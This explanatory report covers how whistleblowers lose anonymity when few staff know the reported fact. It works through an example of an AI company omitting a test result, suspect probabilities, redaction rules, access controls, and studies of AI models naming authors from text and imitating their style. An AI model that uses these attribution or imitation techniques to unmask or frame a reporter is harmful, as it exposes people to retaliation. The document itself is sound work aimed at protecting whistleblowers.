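# Protecting a reporter's anonymity when only a few staff know the fact reported

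## What do anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reporting mean?

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a person or body that might act on it. The whistleblower, called the reporter here, usually works in the organisation and often wants to stay unidentified. Hotlines, regulators, newspapers and lawyers all offer ways to do this, mostly by protecting the reporter's name, address and devices. These protections help less when only a handful of people knew the fact reported, because the fact itself narrows down who could have reported it.

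Suppose a company that develops AI models runs a dangerous-capability test on a new model before releasing it. The test measures whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks. The result is worrying, and the company leaves it out of the safety report it publishes with the model. Eight employees know about the omission, and one of them wants to report it. These eight are the knowing group, meaning the people who knew the reported fact before anyone reported it. Suppose also that the company can work out who they are, which is rarely hard in a small team.

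### Who holds the name

An anonymous report is one whose recipient does not know who made it. If the reporter posts an unsigned letter to a regulator, the regulator has no name to disclose, even if a court or the company's lawyers demand one. They can only look for traces of the reporter's identity, and some systems that look anonymous leave many. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, describe a naive hotline whose web form has no field for a name but which logs the internet address and time of each entry. Combined with network connection records, these usually identify the user, and an employer or a court could make whoever runs the form produce the log.

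The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and undertakes not to tell others. In *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, a guide from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, reporters give their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. A compliance officer, official, lawyer or journalist then knows the name, as does anyone they had to bring in, and any of these people could reveal it by accident or under pressure. For this reason, *One piece of the puzzle*, a set of seminar slides by Schiffner and Berendt (2022), lists "mistaking confidentiality for anonymity" among the threats to a whistleblower. The law can strengthen the undertaking, although someone still knows the name. *Whistleblower's personal data and Directive 2019/1937*, a summary by the law firm KG Legal, quotes the EU rule that member states must ensure that nobody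 discloses a reporter's identity without explicit consent.

A pseudonymous report is one made under a stable alias, so that the recipient can link the reporter's messages to one another but not directly to a name. The alias may be an invented name, or just the case number and password that a hotline issues so that the reporter can log in again and answer questions. Who holds the name depends on how the alias came about. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, sort pseudonyms by who knows the link between alias and person:

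- Everybody may know it, as with a phone number in a public directory.
- Certain parties may know it, as with a bank account, whose holder the bank can look up.
- Nobody but the holder may know it, at least at the start.

If a hotline issues an alias after checking the reporter's work email, someone could make it look up the reporter's name. The hotline would have no name to look up if it instead handed out a random code and kept no record of the connection.

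These definitions overlap. A report under an alias is also anonymous to a recipient who cannot trace the alias, and Berendt and Schiffner point out that much of what vendors sell as anonymous reporting is pseudonymous, since modern systems give reporters a credential they can use to return. This is useful to both sides, but every further message under the same alias adds to what the recipient knows about the person behind it. Pfitzmann and Hansen therefore hold that anonymity is stronger the less often someone reuses a pseudonym, and strongest when each exchange has a new one.

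### Anonymous to whom?

Computer scientists define anonymity relative to a group of people, rather than as a property of the person or the letter. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe an anonymous subject as "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". For a report, the anonymity set is everyone who could be the reporter, given the evidence available to an observer. In Pfitzmann and Hansen's fuller definition, a subject is anonymous from the perspective of an "attacker" if the attacker cannot "sufficiently" identify the subject within the set. An attacker is anybody who tries to identify the subject, whether or not they are entitled to. The word "sufficiently" allows for degrees of anonymity, and for a threshold below which someone no longer counts as anonymous.

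The same report can therefore have several anonymity sets at once. This would happen if the reporter in the example wrote to a regulator, the company then learned what the report alleged, and a newspaper later printed the allegation without naming anyone.

| Observer | Anonymity set if the report is anonymous | Anonymity set if the report is confidential |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Everyone who, as far as it can tell, might have known | One person |
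| The employer | The eight | The eight |
| A colleague among the eight | The other seven | The other seven |
| Newspaper readers | Anyone at the company | Anyone at the company |

The two columns differ only in the regulator's row. Withholding their name protects the reporter against the regulator and against anyone who might get the name from the regulator. That protection can matter a lot, but it doesn't add anyone to the employer's list of possible reporters.

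A colleague who also knows the fact is better placed than the employer to identify the reporter, because she knows that she did not write the report herself. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) works this out in formal logic, using the example of a message that somebody has written on a blackboard before the others come into the room. Everyone present learns that one of them knew the fact and wrote it down. If only two of three people know the fact, the third person can't tell which of them wrote the message, but the knower who didn't write it can tell that the other one did. The paper therefore sets the minimum at three knowers.

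For a message to be safe in their sense, three people must know the fact, three people must also know that there are three such people, and so on up. In practice, an observer considers only the people she believes knew the fact. If a manager believes that only she and one engineer saw the test result, she will suspect the engineer, even if many others read it over someone's shoulder.

Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an observer never forgets, so an anonymity set can shrink as the observer learns more but cannot grow. Staff who join the safety team next month therefore won't help hide the person who reports today. Under the same definition, the size of the set can overstate how well it protects a particular member. Adding unlikely people to the set does nothing for a member who is already a likely suspect. If one of the eight had argued loudly against the omission, for example, the other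 seven would do little to hide her.

### When the message points to its author

Pfitzmann and Hansen were writing about communication networks, and for most of their definitions they assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. This is reasonable for a network engineer, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem for a whistleblower, which is that the content of a report can identify the person who sent it. Berendt and Schiffner start from that problem.

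Berendt and Schiffner separate the channel from the message. A channel is anonymous if nobody can trace a message back along it. Engineers can get close to this with Tor, a network that passes encrypted messages through a chain of computers, each of which can see only its neighbours in the chain. But the content of a message can still reveal who reported. If a report describes illegal conduct discussed at a particular meeting, some people, often including the person accused, know who was there. If it describes a process that only certain employees can see or understand, one of those employees must be its source. They call this "epistemic non-anonymisability" (epistemic meaning to do with knowledge) and think it is perhaps the largest of the threats they list, ahead of careless usernames, logged addresses, workplace surveillance and telltale details such as the time of a report. It can cut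 the anonymity set to very few people or to one.

Even with a flawless channel and perfectly kept confidentiality, the employer in the example would still have eight candidates. Transparency International warns that the nature of a disclosure may allow others to trace it back to the reporter, especially as more people hear of it. Its guide says organisations should tell reporters this honestly, but without scaring them off.

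Reporters can protect their anonymity to some extent by saying less. Berendt and Schiffner mention procedures that encourage reports "as coarse as possible", or that strip out detail afterwards. A great many people could have reported that "the company publishes incomplete safety reports", but an investigator can do little with that without knowing which report or test it refers to. Berendt and Schiffner concede that the information must be specific enough to support a suspicion that justifies legal action, but the details that make a report that specific tend to be known to few people.

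Schiffner and Berendt nevertheless suggest that something can be done. How many people know a fact depends partly on decisions that a company could change: how small managers keep meetings, how tightly they restrict access to files, and whether they log every reader or watermark every printout. In their slides, Schiffner and Berendt give the admittedly fictitious example of "k-anonymous access control", which would presumably mean opening sensitive material to at least some minimum number of people, *k*, so that no one is its only reader. They describe this as giving up some security to encourage whistleblowing, and they leave open who would accept that trade-off for top-secret documents as opposed to, say, accounts. An AI company protecting a dangerous test result has reasons to prefer the security.

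### Why people want anonymity

People who want their identity protected when they report are mostly afraid of retaliation, and the record suggests they have reason to be. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects gaps in the sources), and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered damage to their careers. Four received death threats. In over 40 per cent of cases, fear of retaliation was a reason not to report.

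Only 13 per cent of the sample reported anonymously, but Beri and Baker warn against concluding that few people want to, since the lists contain famous cases and an identifiable whistleblower makes a better news story. The same bias presumably affects the retaliation figures, though it is hard to say by how much. Demand for anonymity looks higher in the National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery*, which reports that the share of US whistleblowers who wished to remain anonymous rose from 24 per cent in 1980 to 58 per cent in 2010, a period in which retaliation also increased significantly.

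The evidence is mixed on whether offering anonymity brings in more reports. An inquiry by the Parliament of Australia heard that some studies find little evidence that it does, while others find that people voice dissent more readily when they can do so anonymously.

The case for anonymity is moral as well as practical. *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2012), a philosophy article, argues that most theorists give too much weight to professional and personal obligations and too little to the duty to expose severe wrongdoing. If that duty is so strong, it seems harsh to require people to ruin themselves to fulfil it. The Whistleblowing International Network, which campaigns for legal protection, says the test should be whether the reporter reasonably believes there is significant misconduct.

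### The objections

Anonymous reports can be harder to investigate. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 1/2006 on the application of EU data protection rules* (2006), Europe's data protection authorities preferred confidential reports to anonymous ones, partly because a company may be unable to verify an accusation if it cannot question the person who made it. They also argued that withholding a name does not guarantee anonymity, since others can identify the reporter by other means. The National Communication Association's article notes that named reporters often seem more credible too. How much this matters depends on the evidence the report provides. If the only evidence is one person's account of a conversation, an investigator who cannot question that person can do little. In the eight-person example, the investigator can demand the test records and compare them with the published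 safety report, so the reporter's identity makes little difference. An alias with a way to reply would address much of the remaining objection, since investigators could then question the reporter.

Accountability is a harder problem, because someone who makes a malicious accusation can usually face consequences only if they signed it. The Working Party feared a culture of denunciation, in which every employee knows that an anonymous complaint could arrive at any time. *Whistleblowing and data protection principles*, a law journal article, traces some of the European hostility back to memories of informing under fascist and communist regimes, although its author thinks critics exaggerated the parallel. Berendt and Schiffner cite research suggesting that a small proportion of reports are abusive. They add that the accused organisation may decide what counts as abuse, which is a reason to be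 careful with claims that abuse is rare or common.

Another objection to anonymity is that it is unfair to the accused, who cannot confront an unknown accuser. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Witness Anonymity* (1997) calls the entitlement to know one's accuser "deep seated". The Human Rights Law Centre's *Anonymous Witnesses and the Right to a Fair Trial* recounts a British judge's view that a defendant must be able to examine the witnesses against him, although European human rights law does not rule out anonymous evidence altogether. Both texts concern trials, where a witness's word may help to convict, whereas a report to a regulator only gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

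The philosopher Frederick Elliston started from a similar idea. He discussed the ethics of concealed whistleblowers in two 1982 works, *Anonymity and whistleblowing* and *Anonymous whistleblowing*, the second of which Berendt and Schiffner quote. Elliston grants that people have a right to protection against false accusations that could end their careers, but "to guarantee this right, the identity of whistleblowers need not be known". In his view, the accused is owed a proper investigation that establishes whether the charge is true, and wide publication of the result. He criticized the demand that the whistleblower come forward and face the accused like a man, calling it a bully's challenge when the powerful make it.

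This seems right for charges that an investigator can check against records, but weaker for charges that depend on whether the reporter is telling the truth. It also places a greater burden on a reporter in a small team than Elliston's wording suggests. To investigate the missing test result properly, the regulator must at some point put the allegation to the company, which then knows what the reporter knew.

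## Why does the content of a report reveal its author in a small team?

Once the company in the example learns what the report alleges, it can trace the report to a person by asking who could have written it.

### Clues in the text

The fact reported is the main clue to who reported it. If only eight of a company's 4,000 employees knew about the omission, the allegation alone narrows the possible reporters to those eight, just as it would in a company of 20. Working for a large company therefore gives the reporter less cover than she might expect. The Parliament of Australia's *Anonymity of whistleblowers* quotes research in which 92.5 per cent of large organisations accepted anonymous reports but only 60.7 per cent of small ones did, and the researchers comment that anonymity is "more feasible" in large organisations. That makes sense for bullying or expenses fraud, which many people might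 notice, but not for a fact that only a few people know.

Details in the report can then narrow the list of eight. People on the same project rarely see all the same things, since some attend a meeting and others read a draft. Each detail that only half of the remaining candidates saw halves the list, so three such details can reduce eight candidates to one. The reporter may not realise that she is including such details, because she often doesn't know who else received an email or stayed to the end of a call. The professional services firm Deloitte told the Australian inquiry that people who communicate directly with their employer may identify themselves by accident, and suggested that an outside service check and redact their messages. Such a service could catch a job title or a mention of "my manager", but it would have even less information than the reporter about who saw which draft.

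The expertise shown in a report can also point to its author. Gold, in *Anonymity*, an article for the Society of Professional Journalists and the Government Accountability Project, warns that an employer can often trace a specific disclosure to one employee's duties and expertise. If all eight saw the test score, but the report also explains why the test probably understated what the model can do, suspicion would fall on whoever built the test. Berendt and Schiffner add that jargon can reveal what kind of job a reporter does, apart from what her writing style might reveal.

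Timing can also rule people in or out. Berendt and Schiffner point out that anyone who can see who was at work may be able to exclude some employees based on the exact time of a report. The content can also show when the report was written. If it quotes Tuesday's draft and doesn't reflect Thursday's correction, the author either wrote it between the two or had stopped receiving drafts.

A reporter's earlier objection inside the company is the hardest clue to remove. Gold cites a 2011 US survey for the claim that more than 95 per cent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally. Smith (2025), in *Inside a Whistleblower’s Ordeal*, reports a lower figure of 84 per cent, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. By the time they go to a journalist or a regulator, Gold writes, "their fingerprints are already on the information". A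 reporter can cut a telling detail from her text, but she can't take back what she said in a meeting three months ago. She had good reason to say it, since objecting internally might have solved the problem without a report.

Tyler Shultz's experience at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later convicted of fraud, fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. According to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016), Shultz emailed Holmes on 11 April 2014. Smith recounts that he also raised his concerns with colleagues and managers, got an insulting reply from the company's president, and resigned. He later spoke to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter on a prepaid phone bought with cash, but Theranos's leaders suspected him within weeks.

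Smith doesn't explain how Theranos came to suspect Tyler Shultz, so we can't conclude that the content gave him away. In *Interview with Theranos Whistleblower and Biotech CEO, Tyler Shultz*, Oldridge (2021) suggests to him that Theranos's lawyers "somehow found out", or led him to think they had. Shultz told Kawasaki, in *Tyler Shultz Truth and Consequences from the Theranos Whistleblower*, that Theranos's side claimed 80 per cent of the newspaper's material came from him alone. If they meant it, they had been matching the content to him. But Shultz remembers the claim as part of a campaign to make him back out, so they may have been bluffing.

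### How fast suspicion concentrates

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, combines these clues. An investigator gives each suspect a weight, multiplies it by the probability of the new evidence if that person were the source, and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The eight employees each start with a weight of 1, and so a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

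Now suppose that one of them, an engineer, had objected to the omission in a meeting, and that this makes her six times as likely to be the source as any of the others. Her weight is 6 and the other seven still have 1 each, so the probability that she is the source is 6/13, or 46 per cent.

Suppose the report also quotes a director's comment striking the test result from the draft. Only the engineer and three others saw that comment. If none of them passed it on, the weights of the four people who didn't see it fall to zero, and the engineer's weight is 6 out of a total of 9, or 67 per cent. Neither clue names her, and the three colleagues who saw the comment could still have written the report.

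Counting the names left on the list would miss most of this change. A better measure starts from entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain the observer still is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that person *i* is the source, and the sum runs over all the suspects. Eight equally likely suspects give 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list would identify the source. The effective set size, 2*ᴴ*, is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer just as uncertain.

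| What the company knows | The engineer | Each other suspect | Entropy | Effective set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people knew the fact | 12.5% | 12.5% (seven people) | 3.00 bits | 8 |
| She had also objected | 46% | 7.7% (seven people) | 2.51 bits | 5.7 |
| The report also has a detail that four people saw | 67% | 11% (three people) | 1.45 bits | 2.7 |

Even the effective set size understates how exposed she is, because it measures only how uncertain the company is overall. A size of 2.7 suggests a bit more than a one-in-three chance that she is the source, but the actual chance is two in three.

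The factor of six is an assumption. Estimating it requires knowing what share of reporters object internally first, and what share of the people who know about a problem but never report it also object. If the first share is the SEC's 84 per cent and the second is half, the factor is (0.84 × 0.5) / (0.16 × 0.5), or about 5. If the second share is a fifth, the factor rises to 21, and the engineer's probability would be 75 per cent before the telling detail and 88 per cent after it. With a factor of two, those probabilities would be 22 and 40 per cent. Six therefore looks moderate, although people who take tips to a financial regulator may behave differently from AI researchers. The factor also depends on who else objected. If all eight had objected in the same meeting, her objection would not help the company distinguish her from the others.

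A suspicion of this strength can easily be wrong. At 46 per cent, the engineer is the company's leading suspect but is more likely innocent than guilty. At 67 per cent, a company that acted on its suspicion would punish the wrong person one time in three. The engineer would struggle to clear herself, since she knew the fact, cared about it and had said so.

By the same arithmetic, if the source is one of the seven who never objected, the engineer's objection lowers that person's apparent probability of being the source from 12.5 to 7.7 per cent. The quiet reporter is safer because the engineer has become the obvious suspect, and a conscientious reporter would want to consider this harm to a colleague beforehand.

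A reporter can also be in a poor legal position when the employer suspects them but has no proof. Gold notes that under US whistleblower laws an employee who claims retaliation must show that the employer knew of the report. An employer that is two-thirds sure who reported can retaliate against that person and still deny that it knew.

### Why removing details often fails

De-identification means removing names and other identifying details from a report. It works well for details an investigator doesn't need, such as the reporter's job title or her seat in the meeting, but badly for those the investigator does need, as the same report at three levels of detail shows.

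| What the reporter writes | Who could have written it | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "On 14 May a director struck the network-intrusion result out of the draft safety report for the new model, with the comment 'not for publication'. The model had completed 9 of the 12 tasks." | The four who saw the comment | Demand that draft and question the director |
| "Before releasing its new model, the company ran a network-intrusion test with a worrying result. Its safety report leaves the result out." | The eight | Demand the records of network-intrusion tests and compare them with the safety report |
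| "The company's safety reports are incomplete." | Anyone at the company | Ask the company whether its reports are complete |

Moving from the longest version to the middle one is often worthwhile. The probability that the engineer wrote the report falls from 67 to 46 per cent, and the investigator can still establish that the company left out the result. But the investigator loses a quick way to find out who decided to omit it, and evidence that the omission was deliberate. A regulator that can demand records could probably recover both, but a journalist can't demand them, so the director's comment might be her only proof that the omission wasn't an oversight.

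Only eight people knew about this omission, so no version between the middle one and the last one keeps the allegation intact and also increases the number of possible authors. A reporter can choose how much detail to add to the fact, but the content of the report still limits the possible authors to the people who knew it.

US rules on patient safety contain a careful legal standard for de-identifying reporters, and it runs into the same limit. Hospitals and other healthcare providers share reports of medical errors under these rules so that others can learn from them. The relevant section, 42 CFR 3.212, is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It counts information as "nonidentifiable" with respect to a reporter if either of two conditions holds:

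- An expert in statistical methods determines that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use the information to identify the reporter, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis.
- Whoever discloses the information has removed a list of identifiers and has no "actual knowledge" that the intended recipient could still identify the reporter. The list includes most places smaller than a state, every part of the incident's date except the year, and any other unique identifying characteristic. It covers the reporter's employer and fellow staff as well as the reporter.

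The rule's test for nonidentifiable information is stricter than deleting names, since it requires some thought about what the reader already knows, but both of its conditions concern the intended reader. When the US Department of Health and Human Services consulted on the rule, someone asked whether information would still qualify if a provider or patient involved in the event could recognise the case. The department answered in the Federal Register (2008) that it would, so long as it met either condition. In a small team, the people involved in the event are the ones a reporter needs to worry about. Under the eCFR text, nonidentifiable information is no longer privileged or confidential once someone discloses it, so if a hospital manager then recognises the case, the rules no longer restrict what she does with the text.

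In public comments on the rule, several commenters thought the standard was so strict that the information would be useless to its recipients, while several others thought readers could too easily reverse engineer it. The department cited this lack of consensus as one reason to keep the standard unchanged. Both groups may well have been right, since the same standard could make some reports useless and leave others easy to reverse engineer.

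The standard suits its purpose, because a hospital in Ohio can learn from a dosing error without knowing where it happened. But a regulator looking into the missing test result has to know which company to approach. If the regulator then gave that company a redacted copy of the report, the company would be the intended recipient, and an expert could not honestly call the risk of identification very small. Removing the employer's name, the date and every unique characteristic would leave a report close to the last version in the table.

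### How compartmentalisation shrinks the knowing group

If editing a report can't increase the number of people who knew the fact, the reporter's anonymity depends on how many knew it to begin with. That number is partly determined by compartmentalisation, which limits knowledge of a project to named staff who need it.

The fewer people who knew about the omission, the closer the engineer's objection comes to identifying her. Suppose 200 employees had known instead of eight, and she was still the only one to object. With the same factor of six, her probability would be 6/205, or about 3 per cent, and the effective set size would be about 195. If only three people had known, her probability would be 6/8, or 75 per cent, even without any other detail from the report.

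Reuters reporting carried by NDTV in autumn 2026 describes both kinds of access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

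OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. The company and one of the five said it has since restricted access to sensitive work. According to another account in the same report, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

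A potential reporter's anonymity may therefore depend on where the fact is stored. Hundreds of people could plausibly have read a worrying result in a company-wide Slack channel, but perhaps only a dozen could have read it in a restricted repository. The larger group protects her less than its size suggests. Reuters's sources called the monorepo dense and complicated, so most people who could have found a given fact there probably never did, and access logs may show who opened the file. AI agents that can search this much material make it more believable that an employee found something outside her own project, but they also make the material easier for a thief to search.

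The security reasons for tightening access are strong. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October, the Justice Department charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers had broken into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model. The company said the intruder had reached only the Slack channels open to all staff. Because all staff could read those channels, a report based on them would have had the largest number of possible authors.

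Some of the pressure for tighter access came from employees raising a safety concern. Since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. They may have been right, but tighter access still makes it harder for the next employee with a concern to report it anonymously.

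Compartmentalisation can also keep people from noticing a problem. Shultz told Oldridge that he wasn't supposed to discuss his work at Theranos with the person at the next lab bench, and that things were bound to go wrong when the people developing a test couldn't talk to the people validating it. According to the Reuters report, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a more open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

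An AI company could reduce the conflict by restricting some facts more tightly than others. A thief would want the weights, the code and the exact method a model used to break into a network. Knowing that the company ran a network-intrusion test, and whether the model passed, is worth much less to a thief, although a competitor might still like to know. The company could keep the technical details to the eight and tell all 200 research staff which tests it ran and whether the model passed. Any of them could then compare the results with the published safety report and notice if one was missing.

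## Can the author be recognised from the writing?

If the company told all 200 of its research staff which tests it had run, the content of a report about a missing result would no longer point to eight people, but the reporter's writing style could still point to her. Stylometry means identifying an author from writing habits, such as favourite words, punctuation, sentence length and spelling mistakes. These habits can remain after the reporter has removed every identifying fact. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives the example of a report too vague to be useful: "Somebody poured a liquid into a recepticle on some date in a room". The misspelling may be one that a particular employee often makes, and putting the date before the place suggests that the writer's first language is German or Dutch.

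Much of stylometry is counting. A standard method, Burrows' Delta, starts with how often each text uses very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", which people choose mostly without thinking. It converts each frequency into a score *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the texts, so that no single word dominates. The distance between texts *A* and *B* is the average gap between their scores over *n* words:

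*Δ*(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*zᵢ*(*A*) − *zᵢ*(*B*)|

The most likely author is the candidate whose known writing is most similar to the report. People's use of common words depends little on the topic, so an employer could in principle compare a report about a safety test with emails about holiday rotas.

This method needs a list of candidates and samples of their writing. The employer in the example only has to choose among eight people and has years of their emails. A newspaper reader has to name the author without a list or samples, which until recently was realistic only for famous writers.

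### Naming the author from one text

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested whether the most capable AI models could tell who wrote a text from that text alone. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of the author's writing. The researchers used unpublished or very recent texts to stop the models from remembering the answer.

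The largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 researchers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One of the paper's authors could check the answers because he had co-chaired the conference programme. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models, identified the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time (50 per cent if the name had to match exactly). Claude Opus 5.5 did so 49 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model with openly available weights, 5 per cent.

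The models could also recover aliases. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31 per cent of Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The rate was 69 per cent for users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13 per cent for those who had posted up to 50 times, and 2 per cent for those with no earlier posts there.

The difference seems to come from how much of a person's writing was in a model's training data. Nobody outside the developers can inspect that data, so Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and prompted them to rate their familiarity with that person. Opus 5.5 identified the author of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people for whom it reported no familiarity. For authors it rated as very familiar, it correctly attributed 92 per cent of short stories and 78 per cent of published peer reviews.

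An employee who has published little is still hard to identify from the writing alone, because her work emails are not normally in a language model's training data. But many researchers at AI companies have published papers and posted online for years, and the ICML reviewers belong to the same profession. If a newspaper printed a report by one of these researchers word for word, a reader who knew nothing about the team might be able to name her. An official holding her unsigned letter might also be able to, which weakens the main advantage of an anonymous report over a confidential one.

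The overall accuracy understates this risk, because the better models' confidence scores gave some indication of when their answers were right. Fable 5.2 was correct for only 27 per cent of the recent public texts. But a quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25 per cent or more, and 87 per cent of those were correct, so someone looking for the source could ignore the less confident answers.

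It is less clear how much of this comes from recognising style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked which researchers worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it. Much of the success with papers may therefore come from knowing who works on what. That knowledge matters less with reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer only 2 per cent of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28 per cent from the review itself.

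Even a review gives the model many clues besides style. Fable 5.2 named one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* after noticing the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. In the ICML experiment, explanations for correct answers tended to cite technical reasoning or earlier research, while those for wrong answers tended to mention the form of the review. A reporter who shows her expertise gives the same kind of clue, even if she writes plainly.

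Short reports are probably safer. Fable 5.2 identified the author in 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

Any safety may be temporary, since a company can keep a report and try again with a later model. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments. Longer reasoning also helped most with people who were barely familiar to the model. Fable 5.2's accuracy on accounts it found "a little familiar" rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at the highest. Deleting old posts would not remove what existing models have already learned from them. Web access could add to the risk. Desai and colleagues cite *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), in which models used web search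 and pools of candidates to match users across sites.

### Choosing from a short list

An employer that already has a list of possible authors doesn't need a model with prior information about the author. In August 2026, in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra gave two models the title and abstract of a scientific paper with five names, one a real author and four others who were usually experts in the same area. Each model ranked the names and gave each a confidence score. Gloire and Mitra then added up the scores from the top of the ranking until they reached 50 per cent, and called the names included the suspect set.

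On average, this reduced five names to about two. The remaining names included the true author in 54 per cent of cases when the true author was the most published of the paper's authors, and in 52 per cent when they were the least published. Two names drawn at random from five would include the author 40 per cent of the time, so this result is weaker than it sounds. In other versions of the test with expert candidates, the figure for a single model ranged from 51.5 to 61.6 per cent, roughly 12 to 22 percentage points above chance.

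For the hardest version, the paper gives the average set size as 2.78 names in the text but 1.78 in a table. If it were 2.78, drawing that many names at random would include the true author 56 per cent of the time, more often than the model's sets did. The table's figure is more plausible, since the model's top two names included the true author in 54 per cent of cases.

The models' first choices were right 37 to 42 per cent of the time, about twice the 20 per cent expected by chance. Gloire and Mitra stress the models' larger lead over twenty graduate researchers, who did the same task and picked the right author first only 11 per cent of the time. But the researchers did worse than chance, so they are a poor standard of comparison.

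Neither model had samples of the candidates' writing, and an abstract has little room for style, so the test mainly measured whether a model could match a topic to a name. When the other four candidates came from random fields, the suspect set contained the author 84 per cent of the time. Eight colleagues on one project would have even more in common than five experts in one area, so matching topics to names would probably help their employer less.

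Samples of writing make a much bigger difference. To get a baseline for their rewriting tool, Staufer and colleagues ran two older kinds of classifier, much less capable than the models above, on film reviews by 62 people. Each classifier attributed 98.8 per cent of the reviews to the right person, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

An employer would probably do less well with work emails. The collection averages 1,000 reviews per person, all written for the same purpose, whereas an email to a colleague and a letter to a regulator are different kinds of writing. Colleagues also pick up each other's jargon and use the same templates. But choosing among eight people is easier than among 62. None of these three studies compared a report with the workplace messages of a small team, so they don't show how accurate an employer would be.

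A match would also not prove who wrote the report. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then asked it who had written them. For 45 per cent of the accounts that it knew and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user. Someone could use such imitations to make a report look like a colleague's work. Even without forgery, the model could mislead an employer, because it explains its answer fluently whether or not it has named the right person.

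### Rewriting the report

The simplest defence is to write briefly and plainly. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German organisation that supports whistleblowers, advises them to write concisely. It told Staufer and colleagues that testimonies often include unnecessary personal details. A reporter can cut those, check her spelling and drop her favourite phrases. It is harder to change habits she doesn't notice, such as how often she writes "but". Neither Staufer and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues measured how well rewriting by hand works.

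Having a model rewrite a text helps hide its author, but how much it helps depends heavily on the kind of text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts twice, telling it to keep the meaning but make the author's style less identifiable. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name each text's author, both from the original and from the rewrites.

| Text | Opus 5.5: original | Opus 5.5: rewritten | Argon: original | Argon: rewritten |
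|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews by six people | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Short stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting removed more than half of the correct answers for the unpublished reviews, but only about a tenth of Opus 5.5's for research papers, probably because a faithful rewrite keeps the subject and the argument. Rewriting also did little to hide well-known writers. Of 34 stories by writers Opus 5.5 knew very well, it named the writers of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards. The test did not include Fable 5.2, which would presumably have named more of them.

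A reporter might be harder to recognise if they give a model bare notes and let it write the whole text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45 per cent of published reviews that a detector labelled as human writing, but for only 3.5 per cent of those labelled as AI-generated. This is only suggestive, since reviewers who leave the writing to AI may also be people the model has less information about.

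Staufer and colleagues built their tool specifically for whistleblowers. It works in four steps:

1. The tool marks each word by how likely it is to identify someone. Names and dates start as high risk, misspelled and unusual words as medium.
2. The reporter adjusts these levels, because she knows things about the workplace that the software can't.
3. The tool deletes risky words, replaces them with vaguer ones ("vehicle" for "car") or bars the language model from using them.
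4. A small language model turns the resulting fragments into readable prose in a neutral style.

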